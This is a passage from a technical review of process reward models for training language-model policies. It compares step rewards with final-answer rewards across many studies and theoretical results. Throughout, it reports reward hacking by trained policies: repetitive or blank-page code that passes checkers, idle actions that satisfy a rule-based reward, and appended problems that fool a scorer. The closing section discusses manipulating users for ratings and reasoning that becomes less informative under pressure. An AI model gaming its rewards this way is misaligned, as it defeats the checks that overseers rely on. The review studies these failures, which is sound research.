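Without the gate, the process score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 updates while the policy's performance stalled. A softer gate, which multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one. With the strict gate, the score rose slowly and the policy kept improving. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 58.5% on the programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for GRPO with outcome and format rewards only. In a separate mathematics experiment, the average rose from 48.0% to 51.5%. Much of that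 gain came from two more correct answers on the 2024 AIME, and the MATH-500 score did not change.

The scorer was not very good. It picked the better explanation in 62.6% of pairs on a benchmark built by Fan and colleagues, where guessing would give 50%. A gate may make a mediocre scorer useful because the scorer only has to rank successful solutions, and its mistakes can't put a failed solution above a successful one.

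The gate also gives up the main advantage of step scores on hard questions. If every solution fails, no process score counts and the policy learns nothing about the task. VPPO instead uses the PRM only when the answer is wrong. With the gate, if every solution passes, the process score is the only reward that varies, and GRPO's standardisation can magnify its errors.

A gate also fails when its check accepts bad outputs. PURE's repetitive solutions passed the answer checker, so they would also have passed a gate. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues rewarded a policy for web pages that compiled and satisfied an automatic code checker. The policy learned to write skeleton code that compiled but displayed a blank page.

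### Judges that explain their verdicts

Another option is to replace the conventional PRM with a generative reward model, which writes a critique before it gives a score. Conventional PRMs generalise poorly to new subjects and formats, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports the same problem with two PRMs trained only on mathematics, whose scores gave limited guidance on other kinds of reasoning. Liu and colleagues find that generative reward models usually outperform plain scorers built on the same language model, particularly at selecting solutions, and that they tend to be better when the underlying model reasons better. They are also slower, which is a serious drawback when training has to score every step of every rollout.

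StepWiser, which Yang and colleagues describe, trains this kind of judge with reinforcement learning, based on how well rollouts turn out. The judge reasons about each step before giving a verdict, so it can use more computation on a difficult step than a PRM that scores each step immediately.

More reasoning helps a scorer find mistakes it missed in the text, but it does not supply information that the text lacks. A judge that sees only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" can reason at length and still correctly find no error. To penalise a policy that stops there, the judge needs to be told that nothing follows or asked to assess progress instead of correctness. Even a judge that sees the complete solution can fail, as the *ScalePRM* scorer did when policies appended an unrelated problem they could solve.

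### A general model as a step judge

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, use a general model that they did not train to judge steps. Their judge, Jev 1.13, is a commercial "decision model" that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. It receives the task, the log of the whole attempt and the final result. For each step, the software asks whether that step made progress, given everything before it. The method, DM-PRM, turns the probability p into a credit:

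credit = (p − average p) / max(standard deviation of p, 0.1)

DM-PRM computes the average and standard deviation over all the steps in the group. The minimum of 0.1 keeps the method from magnifying tiny differences between nearly identical scores. DM-PRM multiplies the credit by a weight and adds the result to the usual outcome advantage. Each step gets credit only for its own score, so scores do not accumulate over a long attempt.

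The tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter agent in two text environments. ALFWorld has household tasks, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet, and WebShop has shopping tasks. At the start of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 ALFWorld tasks in the first batch, and on 14 of 16 in WebShop, so outcomes alone could teach the agent little. These are the success rates after 150 updates:

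| Test | GRPO | GRPO with DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, rooms seen in training | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 63.7% | 92.9% |
| WebShop | 59.1% | 72.2% |

These gains are much larger than any that step scores produced on mathematics. Calls to the judge cost less than $20 per run and took under 2% of the training time.

Asking the judge about progress seems to have stopped it from rewarding valid steps that don't advance the task. As a control, Fan and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that gave 1 to any valid step that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. The agent learned to satisfy the rule by looking around, checking its inventory and examining objects. After 60 updates it succeeded in 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Under DM-PRM, these idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%. Each of these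 results comes from one run.

The method had a different weakness on WebShop, where the untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so the judge scored purchases low and searches high. When the method compared all steps with the same average, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. The judge's individual scores may still have been quite accurate. Suppose searches average 0.8, purchases average 0.2, and a fairly good purchase scores 0.4. That purchase gets negative credit because it falls below the overall average of 0.5, even though the agent can't succeed without buying something.

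Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, which gives the example purchase positive credit. They could detect the problem before training from the judge's average score for each kind of action. But a developer has to define these kinds for each environment, which would be harder for written mathematics than for a website with a few buttons.

The wording of the question also affects results. A version that also gave credit for returning to a known place lowered success in new rooms from 82.9% to 77.1% in a single run. The judge is a closed model with unknown training data, and training stops if the service is unavailable. Because the judge stays fixed, a policy could also drift towards text that the judge overrates. This did not visibly happen in 150 updates with a small agent, but a stronger agent might find exploits that this one missed.

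### Most remedies need known answers

PRMs are most attractive for questions that have no known answer to check against, yet most of these remedies depend on such answers or on another measure of success:

| Remedy | Need for answers or outcomes | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Every training question | A second language model to train |
| Fixed mixture | Every training question | Step scores within a limited range |
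| Falling weight | Especially after the weight reaches zero | A way to choose when to reduce the weight |
| Gating | Every training question | A check that is hard to fool |
| Judge that explains its verdicts | None in principle | A strong model and more computation |
| DM-PRM, as tested | Every attempt | A suitable question and baseline for each environment |

Known answers to a tenth of the problems were enough in PURE's original experiments, but not in the rerun with other PRMs. A small set of known answers corrects an exploit only if the policy also uses that exploit on the questions they cover. If the policy behaves differently on questions without known answers, such as requests for a proof, the checks may never catch it.

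*A Survey of Process Reward Models* describes methods that replace outside labels with a model's own evaluations or consistency tests. These methods could be used without known answers, but a model that misjudges a step may make the same mistake each time, and agreement between its judgements would then reinforce the error.

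## What step rewards add to rewarding the final answer alone

A developer who has known answers can reward the policy for matching them, without training a PRM. Training a PRM is therefore worthwhile only if the policy ends up more accurate, learns faster or reasons more soundly than it would with answer rewards alone.

### Early results on accuracy

*Math-Shepherd* reported the first encouraging results in 2023. Its PRM supervised two 7-billion-parameter policies that had already learned from written solutions. These are their accuracies:

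| Further training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Imitating sampled correct solutions | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with a learned score for the whole solution | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with step scores | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Training with step scores beat training with whole-solution scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points in all four comparisons. But the whole-solution scores also came from a neural network. No run rewarded the policy directly for matching the known answer, so the experiment doesn't show that step scores work better than checking the final answer.

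The policy also seems to have improved beyond the PRM's ability to judge its solutions. Before reinforcement learning, choosing the best of 256 Mistral solutions by PRM score gave 37.3% on MATH-500, compared with 35.1% for taking the most common answer. Afterwards, choosing by PRM score gave 41.1%, and taking the most common answer gave 42.3%.

A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found no advantage for step scores over whole-solution scores on grade-school problems. They trained a 70-billion-parameter policy by expert iteration and tested it without selecting among samples. Its error rate was 34.4% after training with a PRM, 31.2% with a learned whole-solution score and 35.0% with final answers alone. The PRM was trained on much less data, 1,560 human-marked solutions, compared with 96 solutions per training problem for the whole-solution scorer.

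### Gains reported since late 2024

More recent studies usually compare step rewards with rewards based on checking the final answer, the comparison that matters to most developers. The table shows each method's accuracy gain over the baseline in percentage points. For methods with several results, it shows the range across policies or algorithms.

| Method | Year | Policy size (parameters) | Baseline | Gain | Tests |
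|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress rewards | 2024 | 2 and 9 billion | Outcome rewards | over 7 | MATH |
| Clip and Delta | 2024 | 1.5 and 7 billion | Checked answers | −0.4 to 0.9 | MATH |
| PRIME | 2025 | 7 billion | Checked answers | 1.7 to 4.1 | Seven mathematics and programming sets |
| PURE | 2025 | 1.5 and 7 billion | Checked answers | 2.7 to 5.0 | Five mathematics sets |
| TDRM (four of its eight policies) | 2025 | 1.5 to 9 billion | Checked answers | 0.5 to 6.5 | Five mathematics sets |
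| PURE with an unsupervised PRM | 2026 | 1.5 and 7 billion | Checked answers | 0.9 to 4.1 | Three mathematics sets |
| CRM | 2026 | 7 billion | Checked answers | 1.6 | MATH-500 |
| PRPO | 2026 | 1.5 and 7 billion | GRPO | 2.2 to 3.2 | 500 MATH questions |
| VPPO | 2026 | 4 and 8 billion | GRPO without standard deviation | 1.0 to 1.5 | Eight mathematics sets |
| DM-PRM | 2026 | 1.5 billion | GRPO | 13 to 29 | Household and shopping tasks |

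Nearly all the gains in the table are positive, and most of those on mathematics are between 1 and 5 points. The methods can't be reliably ranked from these figures because the policies, questions and tests all differ. Pan and colleagues warn that the choice of algorithm, the training data and how the policy samples solutions affect the apparent benefit of a reward. They consider reported gains hard to interpret and even harder to reproduce.

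PRIME has the fairest comparison in terms of data, because its reward model learns from the same checked answers as the baseline and uses no extra labels. Each update took longer than the baseline's, but PRIME needed less total time to reach the same training reward.

VPPO's comparison is nearly as well controlled. The two runs differ mainly in how they treat failed solutions, and the PRM adds little to the training time. But a 72-billion-parameter judge filtered the PRM's training data, so the policy trained with the PRM may gain some of the larger model's knowledge, while the baseline gains none.

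PURE's comparison is less even. Cheng and colleagues trained their policy with far fewer checked answers than the baseline had, but their PRM had learned from human step labels. PURE's largest gain also comes mostly from one small test. CRM used no checked answers to train the policy, but its PRM's labels came from checked answers.

The progress rewards are the hardest to judge. They produced the largest consistent gain on mathematics, and policies trained with them learned much faster than the baseline, but training each verifier took more than six million sampled continuations. A developer would need that computation in addition to what training the policy requires.

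Some of these gains also have little to do with scoring individual steps. TDRM used one PRM score per solution, and PRPO did only slightly better than adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward. There is therefore better evidence that a PRM can help than that it helps by giving credit step by step.

DM-PRM's gain from step rewards is unusually large. Its agents rarely succeeded at first, so they could learn little from outcomes alone. Step rewards quite plausibly help more on long tasks with rare successes than on mathematics problems that the policy can already sometimes solve.

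### Why DeepSeek abandoned PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using a learned process reward model (PRM). Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the whole training process.

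DeepSeek judged that the benefit didn't justify the computation, but the paper gives no accuracies or compute figures for its PRM experiments, so outsiders can't check how close the decision was. Its claim that PRMs "inevitably" lead to reward hacking is also too strong in general. Two specialised mathematics policies trained for about 500 updates against the unsupervised PRM without visibly exploiting it. But R1-Zero's run lasted 10,400 updates, and nobody has shown that a fixed PRM would remain reliable for that long.

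The difference in scale also means that the published gains from step rewards may shrink for larger models. They come mostly from models of a size at which learning from answers alone can be difficult. No policy in the table above is larger than 9 billion parameters. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their solutions grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. Substantial gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek did succeed with a smaller model in a separate experiment, where a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after about 10,000 updates.

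Imitating a better model is also a strong alternative for developers of small models. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on solutions written by R1 reached 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 updates. That gap is much larger than any gain on mathematics in the table. Imitation requires a stronger model to copy, so it does not help developers at the frontier.

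Most published methods, like DeepSeek's, reward only the final answer. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe the typical reward for a language model as zero at every intermediate token, with a single reward at the end. The survey covers published methods, so it can't show what developers do in training runs they don't describe.

### When outcomes are enough in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from one reward per solution does not take far more data than learning from a reward for every step.

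The method starts with a fixed collection of n solutions, each with H steps. Every step has a true reward, but the data include only the total for each solution. The method searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards, and any algorithm designed for step rewards can then be applied to the data.

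The chosen function can misjudge the parts of a solution and still get the total right. Suppose it overrates the first half by 0.3 and underrates the second half by 0.3. A new policy might combine that first half with the second half of another solution, and then the errors might no longer cancel.

The main theorem limits this danger. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated total reward of a new policy is at most a constant times

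H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did. C is small if every situation the new policy will meet appears reasonably often in the data.

The proof uses the fact that different routes can pass through the same state. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out of it, which makes four complete paths. The function can get all four totals right only if both routes in have the same error and both routes out have the opposite error. The errors then cancel however a new policy combines the routes.

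The paper concludes that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, H. Those factors can be large in practice. To keep the same error bound, the data has to grow with H³, so ten times as many steps would need a thousand times as many solutions. This is an upper limit, and the method may need less data.

Coverage is a bigger problem for language models. In chess, many sequences of moves lead to the same position. In written reasoning, the state is the entire text so far, so two solutions never share a state again once their wording differs, even if both have just established that Ana's change is 8 dollars. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that for models that write token by token, coverage of states becomes coverage of whole solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20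 steps, the ratio for the whole solution is 2²⁰, or about a million. Guarantees for learning from step rewards also depend on coverage, so the comparison with final-answer rewards still formally holds, but both guarantees are then weak.

The theorem's step rewards also add up to the outcome by definition, unlike a PRM's scores. A PRM trained to judge correctness can add information that the outcome does not contain, by giving a low score to a faulty step in a solution with the right answer.

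The same paper also shows that a developer who can sample continuations can reward each step by the change it makes in any fixed policy's expected success. Maximising the total of those changes gives the same best policy as maximising the outcome. Rewarding the level of expected success instead can lead to a worse policy, for example through the filler problem in written solutions.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to policies that collect their own data during training instead of learning from a fixed collection. It gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes, and the amount of data needed again grows with H³ and with a measure of coverage. The algorithm has to fit the reward function and the value function together, because if it fits the reward function first, the policy can get stuck collecting uninformative data.

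They also construct a two-step task that can take far more samples to learn from outcomes alone than from step rewards. With step rewards, the number of samples needed grows with the square of d, the number of dimensions in the reward function, while with outcomes alone it grows exponentially in d. In theory, then, whether step rewards have a large advantage depends on the structure of the task.

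### The step credit that GRPO already gives

Sullivan and Koller proved that GRPO with only a final reward already gives some step-level credit when solutions in a group begin with the same text. The total update to the shared text is the same as if that text had its own reward, equal to the average final reward of the solutions that begin with it.

The proof assumes that the loss averages over all the tokens in the group, instead of averaging within each solution first, and that the algorithm makes only one update per batch. Both choices are common in practice.

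When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with groups of six solutions, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no useful overlap in text. With groups of 36, none of 1,100 did. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a few shared opening words are enough for a group to count. However, the share of overlapping text rose sharply during training as the policy's solutions became more alike.

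The implicit credit stops where solutions diverge. If one solution in a group differs from the others after the first sentence, all its later steps get the same advantage. A PRM can score those steps differently, so step rewards could add finer credit to GRPO if the scores are accurate.

Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the implicit credit. Suppose three of six solutions share an opening. One of them earns a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, while the remaining three solutions earn 0.5 each. Solutions with the shared opening average 0.33, compared with 0.42 for the whole group, so the opening's normalized advantage is −0.22. The update applies that penalty once for each of the three solutions that share the opening, which makes the opening of the best solution less likely.

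The penalty may be reasonable, since the policy currently does worse than average after that opening. But the policy may stop using the opening before it has learned to finish it well. The proposed fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's update by the number of solutions that share that token.

| Policy and drift penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, none | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
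| Qwen 1.5B, 0.04 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 1B, none | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama 1B, 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

These are averages over five mathematics tests. λ-GRPO also reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many updates as GRPO, on average. The fix uses no PRM and adds almost no computation, yet its largest gain, 7.4 points, exceeds nearly every gain on mathematics from step rewards. Part of that gain comes from ordinary GRPO making the model worse than it was before training. Many kinds of change can produce a large margin when the policy is small and the baseline is weak, which is a good reason to give less weight to single results for step rewards too.

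### Flawed reasoning behind right answers

Step rewards might still be worthwhile if they make reasoning sounder without making answers more accurate. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured the soundness of reasoning by asking people to mark the steps of solutions that had reached the right answer. One model, asked how many face masks a character uses in two days, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct total of 12.

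The table compares policies, with a learned scorer choosing each final solution from 96 samples. Two people marked each solution. The first figure is the average of their judgements. The low end of the range counts only errors that both people reported, and the high end counts errors that at least one reported.

| Starting point | Reward during training | Right answers with flawed reasoning | Wrong answers |
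|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | Final answers | 12.4% (2.1 to 22.8) | 16.6% |
| Five worked examples | Learned score for the whole solution | 5.5% (2.6 to 8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Final answers | 3.7% (0.5 to 6.9) | 14.2% |
| Human-written solutions | Learned score for the whole solution | 3.4% (0.0 to 6.8) | 12.7% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 3.8% (0.5 to 7.1) | 12.9% |

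The policy that had seen only five worked examples still produced a lot of flawed reasoning when it was rewarded for final answers. But the lower three rows, where the policy had learned from human solutions and a scorer picked its best ones, are practically identical, so the PRM made no measurable difference to the soundness of the reasoning there.

A learned scorer helped even when its only labels were final answers. Its judgements after each step matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the outcome; for example, an assistant might get better ratings by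 manipulating its users.

### Miracle Steps and rubric rewards

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on soundness. A Miracle Step is a jump to a correct result that the preceding steps don't justify. In one solution, the policy failed twice to find a pair of functions, then wrote down the right pair without justification.

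The researchers suspected that the model was recalling such answers from memory. To test this, they had it answer without showing any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each question. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those where the model had reached a right answer through some other flaw. This fits the memory explanation but doesn't prove it.

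Their remedy was to reward the quality of the whole solution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem. A 4-billion-parameter scorer then read the problem, the scheme and the solution, wrote an analysis and gave a mark from 0 to 10. This method rewards the reasoning process but doesn't score each step separately.

Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter policy with PPO on about 9,000 problems for 200 updates. One copy received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the other received the scorer's mark as its reward. Each copy then wrote up to 1,024 solutions to every question from the 2024 AIME. Verified Pass@1024 is the share of questions for which at least one solution had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. It was 26.7% with answer rewards (about 8 of the 30 questions) and 62.6% with marking schemes (about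 19).

Even counting right answers reached by unsound reasoning, the policy trained on marking schemes solved more of the questions, 83.9% against 57.9%. These figures include every question that was answered correctly at least once in a thousand attempts, and a user who asks once would see a much smaller difference.

The types of flaw changed as well:

| Flaw in solutions with right answers | Answer rewards | Marking schemes |
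|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Ignoring conditions, such as dividing by a possible zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle Steps fell by 71%. Harmless errors became more common, probably because the policy wrote longer solutions with more checks, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the marks from which the scorer learned, and judged the final results, so it could have favoured the policy trained on its own schemes. To check, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts. Gemini wrongly rejected about one in six sound solutions from each policy. It accepted 1 of 153 flawed solutions from the policy trained on marking schemes and 8 of 152 from the other. This check found no sign of such a bias.

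The comparison is uneven, however, because each marking scheme contains advice from a far stronger model about how to solve that particular problem, and the policy trained on answers got no such advice. The experiment shows that assessing reasoning in detail can make it sounder, but not that an ordinary PRM would do the same. When the researchers tested how well different scorers could spot right answers with flawed reasoning, their own scorer reached an F1 of 0.69 and a 7-billion-parameter PRM only 0.38. Of the solutions their scorer gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed. The run was also short, and the researchers acknowledge that a fixed scorer may stop matching the policy as the policy improves.

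### Reasoning that people can endorse

The oldest argument for step rewards is about safety. If people judge each step, they can approve only steps they understand, so training favours reasoning that people can follow and endorse. Rewarding only the result reinforces any strategy that produces it, including one that nobody would have approved. Uesato and colleagues point out a drawback of judging steps, which is that somebody has to understand the work well enough to judge it. In computer chip layout, for example, measuring the finished design is much easier than assessing each decision.

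They also argue that step rewards can remove a model's incentive to tamper with its feedback. Suppose an assistant's reward is a user's overall satisfaction after many conversations. Training could then favour steering the user towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action separately, an early action gains nothing from changing the ratings of later ones.

The tampering argument works only if each step gets credit for its own score alone. Under sum-form credit, an early step also gets credit for anything that raises later scores, including successfully misleading the scorer, so the incentive to tamper returns. Most research on step rewards treats the rule for combining scores as a matter of accuracy and stability, but the rule also affects this incentive.

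Sound steps also may not show how a model reached its answer, because written reasoning does not necessarily represent the computation inside the network, as Uesato and colleagues note. A policy that remembers the answer to Ana's problem could learn to write a flawless derivation before it, and a scorer could not tell that the answer was recalled. The fall in Miracle Steps could therefore mean that the policy derives more of its answers, or that it has become better at justifying answers it recalls. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that strong pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative about what the model is doing. So rewarding good steps can make a solution more useful to a student learning the method but less useful to a developer who wants to know how the model reached its answer.
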